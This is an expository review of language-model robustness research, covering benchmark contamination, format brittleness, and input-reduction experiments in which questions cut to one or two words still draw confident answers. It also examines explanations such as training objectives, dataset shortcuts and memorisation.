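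Critics have objected that a new model could lead such a leaderboard just by making different mistakes from the models used to select the examples. Wang and colleagues reply that ELECTRA was not used in the selection and still scored lower than RoBERTa, which averaged 50.21. But ELECTRA did worse than RoBERTa on only two of the five tasks, MNLI and a smaller task of the same type, and slightly better on the other three. On MNLI it scored about 15% and 20% on the two halves of the test, below the 33% expected from guessing, so on that task it clearly makes many of the same errors as the other models.

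### Contamination and saturation

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can distort a robustness score in either direction. A model's drop on altered questions looks too large if it has memorised only the originals, and too small if it has also memorised the altered ones, which can enter training data because researchers publish them on the web. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues found signs that models had memorised original problems from GSM8K. Most of the models they tested scored higher on the originals than they did on average over new versions of the same problems.

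Wang and colleagues keep the AdvGLUE test set private and ask researchers to upload their models for scoring. This does not work for models that a company runs only on its own servers, because the tester has to send the company every question.

A benchmark is saturated when the models being compared all score so high that the remaining differences reflect noise, formatting or mistakes in the answer key. Romanou and colleagues look for this by splitting the variation in a model's results into two parts:

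Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance between questions is high when a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The variance within questions is high when a model gets the same question right in some formats and wrong in others. The brittleness score is the variance within questions divided by the total variance. For the ten-question example above, the total variance is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134 and the variance within questions is 3 × (0.8 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.048, so the brittleness score is 36%.

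Romanou and colleagues found that brittleness was around half for most of the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and above 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It was over half for two of the benchmarks, the general-knowledge test MMLU and the science test GPQA, which they conclude are saturated.

That explanation is plausible for MMLU. If a model got 49 of the 50 versions in the example right, its accuracy would be 98% and its brittleness score 82%, because most of the remaining variation would be between versions of one question. But a model that guessed on every question would also have a brittleness score close to 100%. The models mostly answered with just a letter, without showing any working, so guessing may explain part of the result on GPQA's graduate-level questions. Each model also answered each version only once, so some of the variation is randomness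 in its answers.

### Rankings that change with the format

People often use benchmarks to rank models, but small changes in format can alter the order. In *Brittlebench*, applying a single kind of edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, but some edits changed the order more substantially. Adding quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt lowered the correlation between the old and new rankings to between 0.63 and 0.67, where 1 means the same order. Adding extra spaces around punctuation or splitting words had a smaller effect, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91.

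The larger commercial models also lost points. On average over six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful word-level edit lowered scores by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and would probably have done better with more. When Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from three such edits fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

The order of the options in a multiple-choice test can affect a model's score. When Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues shuffled the options in MMLU (*Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, 2024), every model they tested lost accuracy, some more than others. Barker and colleagues cite a finding that reordering the options can move a model by up to eight places in a ranking.

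Much of this effect comes from a preference for certain positions. To measure it, *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) proposes putting every right answer in the same position, then repeating the test for each of the other positions. On coding questions, *CodeMMLU* (2024) reports that performance fell by an average of 25% when the right answer was always option A, and rose by 15.49% when it was always option B. A model that favours B can therefore score higher or lower depending on where the right answers are placed.

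Even in these earlier tests, reordering the answer options affected stronger models less. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 held up better than most in *CodeMMLU*, and *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) found larger changes in accuracy for GPT-3.5-turbo than for GPT-4. The effect may be smaller in current models, but *Brittlebench* does not settle this because its main analysis does not cover reordering the options. Testing each question with several orders and averaging the results is an easy precaution.

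### Generating new versions of each problem

A program that generates new versions of a problem makes memorised answers less useful, and it can calculate the right answer to each version. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition that applies this idea to 180 problems of mathematical-olympiad difficulty, half of which have never appeared on the internet. For each problem, mathematicians write a template with a short program that works out the answer. In a geometry problem, for example, the three side lengths of a triangle become inputs that can change within set limits.

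The competitors receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change, such as rewording, renaming, typos or a distractor, and must predict whether the model will still be right on the changed versions. They may examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. The organisers label a model as not robust if it fails on most of the changed versions, so the label is closer to an average-case measure than a worst-case one. They leave out unclear cases. The final test uses 30 private problems and runs on the organisers' servers without internet access.

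In an early trial on one small model, a classifier that used the model's internal activity predicted the label with 58.4% accuracy, and one that used signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69.2%. Guessing would give 50%. Štefánik and colleagues planned to publish the final results on 1 December 2026.

Their proposal includes examples of strong models failing. GPT-5.2's success rate on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after a rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 60% to 30% on another after typos were added. These are selected examples, each from a single problem. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per version, so a fall from 60% to 30% could easily be chance.

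Generated problems can also have wrong answer keys. The published program for the triangle problem searches for the answer among fractions with denominators below 1,000. If new side lengths led to a larger denominator, it would calculate the wrong answer, so the organisers need to exclude such cases.

### Which older benchmarks still separate models?

By 2020, scores on SQuAD 1.1 no longer distinguished the best extractive models from people, though scores on the Amazon questions still did. Neither set suits current language models, because both are scored with F1. AdvGLUE distinguished between the models of 2021 much better than GLUE did. Ten models scored within 8 points of each other on GLUE and spread over 31 points on AdvGLUE, but all ten were small by current standards.

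Among the school mathematics sets, GSM8K still separated the three open-weight models that Barker and colleagues tested in 2026. Their scores were 13 points apart on the original problems and 14 on the renumbered ones. On MultiArith the gaps were only 3 and 2 points, so that set is now of little use for comparing models. But even GSM8K is too easy to rank the strongest models, since GPT-4o already solved nearly all of the new versions in 2024.

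Adding distractors can make an old benchmark informative again. Placing a misleading passage beside each AIME problem widened the score gap between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1-0528 from 17 points to nearly 49. Stronger models have come out since, and they may lose fewer points when distractors are added.

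## How does a model answer when most of the question has been deleted?

An extractive model can keep its answer and most of its confidence after all but one or two words of a question are deleted. Feng and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a procedure called input reduction, which deletes a question's words one at a time while the model's answer stays the same. The Tesla question that was reduced to "did" comes from that experiment. Later researchers deleted words from the inputs of large language models, usually without requiring the answer to stay the same, and measured how much the answers or the stated confidence changed.

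### The deletion procedure

The SQuAD model in the experiment was the Document Reader from DrQA, which selects a span much as BiDAF does. Input reduction shortens only the question, so the model always has the full passage, which contains the answer.

The procedure needs a measure of how much each word matters. Let x be the question, y the model's original answer and f(y | x) the probability it assigns to that answer. The importance of the word xᵢ is

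g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ),

where x₋ᵢ is the question without that word. Suppose the probability is 0.80 for the full question, 0.35 without "where" and 0.82 without "the" (invented figures). Then "where" has an importance of 0.45 and "the" has an importance of −0.02. A negative value means that the model is more confident without the word.

Calculating these values exactly takes one run of the model for every word in the question. Feng and colleagues used a faster approximation. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, eᵢ, and the gradient measures how quickly the probability changes as each of those numbers changes. Multiplying each number by its gradient and adding up the products gives

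g(xᵢ | x) ≈ eᵢ · ∇f(y | x).

This estimates how far the probability would fall if every number in eᵢ went to zero, assuming the probability changes at a constant rate. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the estimates for every word. The approximation picked the same words for deletion as the exact calculation.

The deletion itself is a loop:

1. Estimate the importance of every word still in the question.
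2. Delete the word with the lowest importance.
3. Run the model on the whole passage and the shortened question.
4. If the model selects exactly the same span as it did at the start, return to step 1. Otherwise, put the last word back and stop.

Step 4 compares the model's answer with its original answer, not the reference answer, so accuracy cannot change. The informative results are how short the questions become and how confident the model remains.

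The loop always deletes the word whose removal least reduces the model's confidence in its original answer. This favours fragments that keep confidence high, although the loop doesn't require it to stay high. The results show that such fragments exist and are easy to find, but not how confident the model would be on a question shortened at random.

Always deleting the least important word can also end the loop too early, because a different choice at the start might have allowed more deletions later. To find the shortest possible questions, Feng and colleagues added beam search, which follows several partly reduced questions at once. At each step it considers deleting any of the k least important words, where

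k = max(1, min(5, L − 3))

and L is the number of words remaining. A ten-word question has five candidates for deletion, a six-word question has three, and a question of four words or fewer has one. Searching more widely than five gave similar results.

### Two questions, word by word

In the passage about Tesla, Astor meant his money for a new lighting system, but Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. A reader needs the words "spend" and "money" in the question to choose between these two uses. The model chose the right one without either word, and it was more confident when only "did" remained, a word that does not occur in the passage, than when it had the full question. Confidence can rise like this because some words have negative importance, and the loop deletes those first.

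Feng and colleagues show every step for another question. In the passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility before the Super Bowl, while the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model answers Stanford University at every step. The table gives its probabilities for the first and last words of that answer.

| Question | Start probability | End probability | Word deleted next |
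|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | (end) |

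The first deletion, "Broncos", makes the question unanswerable, because a reader can no longer tell which team it is about and the passage gives a different practice site for each. Yet "Broncos" had the lowest importance of any word in the question. The product of the two probabilities was 0.80 for the full question and 0.84 when only "Where did practice Super?" remained. It fell to 0.20 once "Where" was gone, although the model still chose Stanford.

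The size of that last drop suggests that the model relied mainly on "Where" to look for a place and on the remaining words to pick one of the places in the passage. This fits what Wallace and colleagues concluded from their trigger texts, that SQuAD models depend heavily on the type of question. A model that doesn't need the word "Broncos" to answer Stanford might give the same answer if the question were about the Panthers. Welbl and colleagues looked for this kind of error by swapping names.

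Another Broncos question shows the same weakness. In the passage, the Broncos beat the Pittsburgh Steelers in one round and the New England Patriots in the AFC Championship game. When "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" was cut to "Who the defeat the", the model gave the same answer, though nothing in the fragment identifies the game.

### How short the questions became, and what people made of them

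On SQuAD, the reduced questions averaged 2.27 words, and the model was only slightly less confident on them than on the originals. Feng and colleagues found much the same with different models on two other tasks. In SNLI, a model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.50 words. In VQA, a model answers questions about images, and the questions shrank to an average of 2.30 words.

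In one SNLI example, the first sentence describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the second describes two men dancing there. The model labelled the pair a contradiction with a probability of 0.977. When the second sentence was cut to "dancing", which the first sentence supports, the model still chose contradiction, with a probability of 0.706. In a VQA example, "What color is the flower?" was cut to "flower?", and the model still answered "yellow" with a probability above 0.8.

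Feng and colleagues tested whether these fragments, which look meaningless, contain a clue that a careful reader could use. For each task, they took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowdworkers answered the original versions and another answered the reduced ones.

In a separate test, a program deleted random words from each original input until it was as short as the reduced version. Crowdworkers read the original beside the two shortened versions and chose which shortened version they preferred. If input reduction kept the most meaningful words, people should have preferred its version much more than half the time.

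| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred the reduced version to a random cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

On SQuAD, people's F1 fell by almost 49 points when most of the question was deleted, while the model's answers did not change. On SNLI, people's scores held nearly steady only on the examples whose correct answer is "neither". Most people would probably choose "neither" when the second sentence says almost nothing, so they could be right without understanding it.

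People still scored 31.72 on the reduced SQuAD questions. A short passage offers only a few plausible answers, so a reader can sometimes guess all or part of the right one. The model cannot decline to answer, so the most prominent phrase in the passage is a sensible guess. But the model gives its guess a probability of about 0.9, which is much too high for these questions.

The preference test is weaker evidence than the fall in scores. A preference of 53.7% is close to chance, as one would expect if the surviving words meant no more to people than random ones. But when only two words remain, almost no choice of words would convey the question, so people may have had little reason to prefer either version. The VQA fragments, at 61.6%, seem to have kept slightly more meaning.

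The fragments also worked on a model that had not been used to choose them. Feng and colleagues took 50 reduced SNLI examples from each of the three classes, and a model with a different design made the same prediction for 81.3% of them. Two models guessing independently and evenly among the three labels would agree on about a third. The nonsense that AddAny found for SQuAD transferred much less well, perhaps because input reduction only removes words that models can evidently do without. Feng and colleagues attribute the models' high confidence mainly to a training method that does not train them to be unsure of such inputs, and they tried to correct it with further training on reduced examples.

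### What this implied for word-importance heatmaps

Developers and researchers often explain a model's answer with a heatmap, which colours each word of the input according to its importance. One way to calculate the colours is to delete each word in turn and record the fall in confidence, as in the formula for g. On SQuAD, deleting the words that weren't highlighted usually left nonsense. This casts doubt on the natural reading of a heatmap, that the model bases its answer on the highlighted words, because those words should then form a short question that still makes sense.

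One reason is that the importance values change as the question gets shorter. In one example, the passage describes how Death Wish Coffee won a free television advertisement in a contest run by QuickBooks, and the question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks?" At first, "advertisement" was the most important word. After the loop deleted "QuickBooks", which had ranked as least important, "advertisement" became the least important word, so the loop deleted it next. A heatmap therefore describes the effect of deleting one word from one exact version of the question, and its values cannot be added up to predict the effect of deleting several.

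Heatmaps can still expose a fault. A heatmap of the original question about the Super Bowl would not highlight "Broncos", and a reader could correctly conclude that the model was ignoring the team's name. Feng and colleagues point out that a heatmap of the full question does not show the fault if the model stops using an essential word only after a few others have been removed.

### Deleting words from a language model's input

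Deleting words from a question can also test a language model's stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, removed words from questions in order of importance and recorded the models' answers and stated confidence. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, which newer models have since replaced. Even with most of the words gone, average stated confidence differed from its original level by less than 15%. As the deletions continued, confidence rose and fell without a clear pattern, while the answers changed more and more often.

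Obadinma and Zhu seem to have removed the most important words first, so a question would lose its meaning early, whereas the input reduction used in the 2018 experiment starts with the least important. Unlike that experiment, theirs also let the answer change. The DrQA model kept one answer with high confidence, but the language models often switched to another answer and gave it about the same confidence. Their stated confidence hardly depended on the wording of the question, although their answers did, as they should.

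On three sets of intact questions, GPT-3.5 stated an average confidence of about 94% to 96% when asked for only an answer and a percentage. A fall of 15% from there would leave it at about 80%, which is far too high for a question that has lost most of its words. Large rises and falls on individual questions could also cancel out in the average, so the result does not show that the models never detected the missing words.

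The same loop of deleting text and checking the output can also make prompts cheaper by shortening them. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies it to few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples of a task. A program removed an average of 65.3% of the characters without changing the content of the model's output. The share removed ranged from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B.

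The two largest models, with about 70 billion parameters each, tolerated the most deletion, averaging 85.8% and 79.1%. However, Mistral-Small-24B tolerated less on average (44.1%) than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B (51.7%). Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5, which makes a model's output more random, increased the deletable share by 11.3 points for Mistral-Small-24B but reduced it by 14.7 points for Qwen-2.5-32B.

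Tolerating deletion is not a fault here, because a few-shot prompt repeats a lot of information and a capable model may be able to work out the task from whatever remains. Keeping the same answer is a failure only when the remaining text no longer determines it. Feng and colleagues' argument therefore depends on their human experiments, since without them a reduced question might simply be a shorter one that still determines the answer.

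### Stripping questions by word class

Some chatbot users write in a clipped "caveman" style, leaving out small words to reduce the number of tokens they pay for. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) tested how this affects eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11,465 questions from five datasets. A program labelled each word's part of speech and deleted whole classes of words at four levels of severity. It applied the same rule to every model regardless of the model's answers, so the deletions were not chosen to cause failures. The program filtered the user's entire message, which for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, seems to include the passage. Input reduction leaves the passage intact.

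In one of the problems, from GSM8K, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, uses four for muffins and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. Keeping only the nouns and numbers leaves roughly "Janet ducks 16 eggs day three breakfast morning muffins friends day four remainder farmers market 2 duck egg dollars day farmers market". A person could probably still guess what to calculate. The strictest level keeps only the first 15 of these words, ending at the first "market", so the price is missing and nobody could work out the answer.

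The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The limit is the maximum length of the model's reply, which Adeyemi and colleagues lowered at each level.

| Words kept | Reply limit (tokens) | GPT-4o, GSM8K | GPT-5.4, GSM8K | GPT-4o, BoolQ | Sonnet 4.6, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 89.8 | 90.8 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| All except articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar small words | 300 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
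| Nouns, verbs and numbers | 200 | 22.1 | 41.5 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| Nouns and numbers | 150 | 5.8 | 18.9 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| The first 15 nouns and numbers | 20 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Deleting the small words lowered the models' accuracy by 6 to 15 points, and accuracy collapsed once the adjectives and pronouns were deleted too. GPT-5.4 held up better than GPT-4o on GSM8K at every level of deletion. The paper lists GPT-5.4 under the identifier of an August 2025 version of GPT-5, so the GPT-5.4 label may be wrong.

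Random "yes" or "no" answers would score about 50% on BoolQ, so the lowest scores, near 5%, mean that the models mostly gave no answer that the grading program could recognise. The program counts such replies as wrong. Some of them may have correctly pointed out that the question was incomplete, but the accuracy score does not distinguish them from mistakes.

The reply limits probably account for much of the collapse as well. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Haiku 4.5's replies to intact questions averaged 170 tokens. Its replies averaged 147 tokens under a 150-token limit and exactly 20 under a 20-token limit, so the limits must have cut most of them short, possibly before they reached an answer.

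The grading also missed correct answers to intact questions. Haiku 4.5 scored 22.4% on the original GSM8K problems with a general instruction, and 95.1% when the instruction asked for step-by-step reasoning and specified the form of the final answer. The table's scores on intact questions are more believable, but its lower rows still combine the effects of lost meaning, shortened replies and grading failures. The results are good evidence that models lose accuracy when a question loses its grammar, but weak evidence of how models respond to nonsense.

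The models may at least have processed the damaged questions differently. Leaving out the small words shortened messages by about 15 tokens on average, but GPT-5.4's output grew by 18 tokens, Sonnet 4.6's by 13 and Haiku 4.5's by 10. GPT-4o's output stayed the same length. Output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, so the average cost rose by 3% to 15% for the three models that wrote more. Adeyemi and colleagues interpret the extra length as compensation for the missing words, but they did not measure whether the models were also less sure of their answers.

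Models still lost accuracy when Adeyemi and colleagues shortened questions with LLMLingua-2, a program trained to delete the tokens that carry the least information. When it kept about half of each question, three models solved only 20% to 35% of the GSM8K problems. When it kept about 80%, the one model they retested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, solved 66%, compared with 77.4% when the questions were intact.

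LLMLingua-2 shortened the problem about Janet from 64 tokens to 30: "Janet ducks lay 16 eggs. eats three breakfast bakes muffins. sells remainder", followed by the market, the price and "dollars?". This version reads more naturally than a list of nouns, but it omits that four eggs go into the muffins. A model that used only this text would calculate (16 − 3) × 2 = 26. A model that had memorised the original problem might still answer 18 and receive full marks. The best reply would be that the problem does not say how many eggs Janet uses for baking, but the grading program would mark that reply wrong.

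## Why do models stay confident on questions that make no sense?

When Feng and colleagues cut SQuAD questions down to a word or two, people could no longer answer most of them, but the model gave the same answers with nearly the same confidence. Researchers have proposed several causes. The training objective may never teach a model to be unsure, or the dataset may contain cues that make most of the question unnecessary. The remaining words may be enough to settle the answer, in which case the confidence is justified. Language models can decline to answer, but the usual way of scoring them may reward guessing instead. More than one of these explanations can be true, and the evidence for them comes from different models and tasks.

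### Training without unanswerable questions

Maximum likelihood training adjusts an extractive model's parameters to make the correct answers in the training data as probable as possible. Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its passage, so training always favors moving probability onto some span. An even spread of probability over the passage would indicate uncertainty, but no training example rewards this.

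Training can also lower the loss by raising the model's confidence in answers it already gets right. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Raising the probability to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.01 without changing the answer. Feng and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that, late in training, models reduce their loss by becoming more confident, without becoming more accurate on held-out data. This makes them overconfident even on ordinary questions.

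Image researchers had already seen models give confident answers on meaningless inputs. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues observed that image classifiers sometimes labelled pure noise with high confidence. They called such inputs rubbish examples because a person would see at once that they belong to no class. They explained the confidence by arguing that neural networks behave much like linear functions. A linear classifier adds up weighted input values, so its score for a class keeps growing as the input moves in a direction that favours that class, even far beyond anything in the training data.

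Reduced questions fit the definition of rubbish examples, but they are much closer to valid inputs than noise images are. Deleting only "Broncos" from the question about the Super Bowl practice site made it unanswerable. A filter that rejects strange-looking inputs would probably catch a noise image more easily than a question with one word missing.

Feng and colleagues tested whether overfitting late in training was the cause. They saved a copy of the DrQA model after each pass through the training data and ran input reduction on every copy. The earlier copies gave similar results to the final one, so stopping training sooner would not have solved the problem. The researchers conclude that models need a training objective designed with uncertainty in mind. The test is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it, because every copy was trained with the same objective on the same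 answerable questions.

Developers often correct overconfidence after training by dividing all of a model's scores by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. They choose the temperature that brings confidence closest to accuracy on a small held-out set. Feng and colleagues point out that this method cannot correct confidence on specific inputs, because developers fit the temperature to the model's overall confidence.

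The Tesla question shows why. If its passage contained only two possible answers, a temperature of 2 would replace the odds of the favoured answer with their square root. The model's confidence would fall from 0.78 (odds of 0.78/0.22 = 3.5) to 0.65 on the full question, and from 0.91 to 0.76 on the one-word question "did". The model would still be more confident on "did", and a temperature high enough to make it unsure about "did" would make it even less sure about the full question.

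In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) tested whether better-calibrated models behave more sensibly. Earlier research had found that pre-trained models were better calibrated on unfamiliar data than models without pre-training, with calibration errors up to 3.5 times lower. If general overconfidence made models confident on nonsensical questions, pre-trained models should need longer and more meaningful question fragments to keep their answers. But the fragments averaged 2.3 tokens for BERT and 2.7 for XLNet on SQuAD, compared with 2.0 for DrQA. They were just as short on five other datasets. In 85% of SQuAD cases, BERT gave its answer a higher probability on the fragment than on the full question.

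Longpre and colleagues conclude that poor calibration does not explain models' confidence on the fragments. Their experiment shows that better calibration on average is not enough to prevent it. However, BERT and XLNet also learned the task from answerable questions alone, so the training objective could still explain the confidence. The 85% figure is evidence of poor calibration on these inputs, though the procedure inflates it by always deleting the word whose removal leaves confidence highest.

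### Cues that make the question unnecessary

A shortcut is a superficial cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset without requiring the understanding the dataset is meant to test. If passages revealed their answers on their own, a model would lose little when the question was reduced to the word "did".

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, measured how much the question and the passage each contribute to a model's score. For a passage-only version of a dataset, they gave each passage a randomly chosen question but kept the original answer, so a model could learn only which parts of a passage tend to be answers. For a question-only version, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. The table gives F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets.

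| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI task 3 (short stories written by a program) | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| bAbI task 18 (same source) | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| Children's books, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Who-did-What (news, missing names) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN (news, names replaced by codes) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

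On some of these tests, a model did as well or better without the question or without the passage, but on SQuAD it needed both. The passage-only model's answer on SQuAD matched the reference exactly only 10.9% of the time, so a well-calibrated model with no question should give its answers an average probability of about 0.11. The probability of 0.91 that the model gave its answer when the question was just "did" is far higher than the passage alone can justify.

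These baselines remove the whole question, but a fragment often keeps a word such as "where" that signals the type of answer. Kaushik and Lipton's experiment would not detect a model that relies on that word together with the passage, as DrQA seems to have done on the Broncos question.

Longpre and colleagues report that the most common fragment on SQuAD, in 40% of cases, was an empty question. A model given no question returns the same span every time it reads a given passage, so it could keep its original answer to 40% of the questions only if questions about the same passage very often shared an answer. The passage-only baseline's score of 10.9% suggests that they do not, so the 40% figure calls for caution.

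Longpre and colleagues also tested whether the fragments come from quirks of one dataset. They trained BERT on different datasets, had each model reduce the same questions, and measured what share of the words in a pair of fragments appeared in both, so "news" and "news cinema" would overlap by 50%. Fragments from models trained on different datasets overlapped by 31% to 40% on average, compared with 8% to 19% when one of the two was a random cut. Fragments from models that differed only in their random training seed overlapped by 57%, which suggests that the dataset still has some influence.

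The fragments chosen by one model also helped models trained on other datasets, which had a much higher F1 on them than on random cuts of the same length. On average, the fragments closed 46.6% of the gap between random cuts and full questions. For example, a model that scored 60 on full questions and 30 on random cuts (invented figures) would score about 44 on the fragments.

Longpre and colleagues take this as evidence against dataset-specific cues, and suggest that the fragments contain signals that models can use but people cannot interpret. But a shortcut can also work across datasets. The word "when" indicates that the answer is a date in almost any dataset, so a model that looks for the most prominent date would do fairly well on such questions without understanding the rest of the question.

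### Do current language models use shortcuts or memory?

Another possibility is that large language models recognise a damaged test question because they saw the original during training. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tried to distinguish this from the use of shortcuts. Most of their tests are on sentence inference, in which a model judges how a second sentence relates to a first, as in SNLI. They damaged the sentences in fixed ways, such as deleting every noun or shuffling the words, and tested eight language models alongside older models such as RoBERTa.

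MNLI, the inference test that is also part of AdvGLUE, contains cues that its writers left in the second sentences. For example, a second sentence that contradicts the first often contains "not" or "never". A simple classifier that never saw the first sentence was right on 54.3% of MNLI items, compared with about 33% for guessing. It was right on only 42% to 43% of items in ANLI, whose writers, unlike MNLI's, had to produce second sentences that fooled strong models.

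Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 × (score on damaged input − chance) / (score on intact input − chance)

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on a three-way choice retains 100 × (70 − 33.3) / (90 − 33.3) = 65% of its accuracy above chance. The table gives this percentage, R, after every noun is deleted.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
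| RoBERTa | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43 | 38 |

Every model that answered directly retained more on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 retained almost the same share on MNLI.

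Memorisation does not explain this gap well. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pre-training data of an earlier version of OLMo for 13-word sequences from the tests. They found the first sentence or passage of 72% of items in the first round of ANLI, but of only 21% of MNLI items. If seeing test text in training protected a model, ANLI should have held up better than MNLI. They also compared items whose text they had found with the rest, in 80 combinations of model, test and type of damage. Only seven differences were statistically reliable, when about four would be expected by chance, and the seven went in both directions.

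They then built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen in training. Two other language models wrote the second sentences, some under MNLI's instructions and others under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. When the nouns were removed, all eight models retained more on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models tested this way. This is the strongest evidence for shortcuts, because the results change with the cues themselves. However, a single volunteer checked most of the items, and the cue-free sentences were also longer, which weakens the comparison.

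Grok 4.7 was the exception on the older tests. It retained 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, and it was more accurate on intact ANLI than on intact MNLI. This might mean that reasoning before answering makes a model depend less on cues. But the result comes from one model on 400 items per task, and Grok also retained more on the new MNLI-style items (50%) than on the cue-free ones (42%).

The damaged inputs also pushed models towards a default answer. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52% on intact ones. For most models, the R values correct for this by subtracting each label's average score before determining the model's choice. Without the correction, DeepSeek's R value on MNLI would be 22% instead of 49%. This failure differs from DrQA's on its fragments, where the model kept its original answer.

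The experiment measures accuracy, not confidence, and sentence inference is a different task from finding an answer in a passage. The experiment is most relevant to the reduced SNLI examples from 2018, which had a similar format. Even for those examples, Feng and colleagues did not think cues were the main cause. The cues that SNLI's writers left in the second sentence allow a model to ignore the first, but input reduction deletes words from the second sentence. That should destroy many of the cues, yet the model's prediction did not change.

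### When the remaining words are enough

Shortening a question is harmless if the remaining words still determine the answer. A careful reader of the passage could answer the search query "Broncos practice Super Bowl" even though it isn't a grammatical question, and a model should answer it too.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that the prompts people write for language models contain a lot of redundant text. *Prompt Minimization* (Juston, Karim and colleagues, 2026) used language models to shorten 60 long prompts, averaging 128 words, as much as possible without losing their meaning. The shortened prompts were 4% to 25% of their original length, depending on the method and model. The outputs scored 0.88 to 0.90 on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning and has a maximum of 1.

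These results do not justify answering the reduced question "did", because the rewriting was meant to preserve meaning and input reduction is not. They may also overstate how much text is redundant. At 4% of its original length, a 128-word prompt would have about five words left, too few to keep many of the details. The similarity scores may be high mostly because both outputs were about the same subject. Juston and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss differences in meaning, and that language models wrote their prompts, so results may differ for prompts that experts write with strict requirements.

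In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, the program deleted text from the instructions and worked examples, but not from the new inputs the model had to process. The paper also tested whether a prompt shortened for one model worked on five others. The prompt shortened for Gemma-2-9B, at about 90 tokens, led the other models to the right output 96.7% of the time. The one for Llama-3.3-70B, at about 29 tokens, did so only about 49% of the time, and the one for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of them. The paper attributes these failures to heavy cutting that removes content other models still need, so some of the deleted text was redundant only for the model the prompt was shortened for.

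Getting the same prediction from other models does not prove that a reduced input keeps enough text to determine the answer. The reduced SNLI examples usually produced the same prediction on a second model, but people did much worse on them. Different models may share a flaw, so the better test is whether an informed person could still work out the answer.

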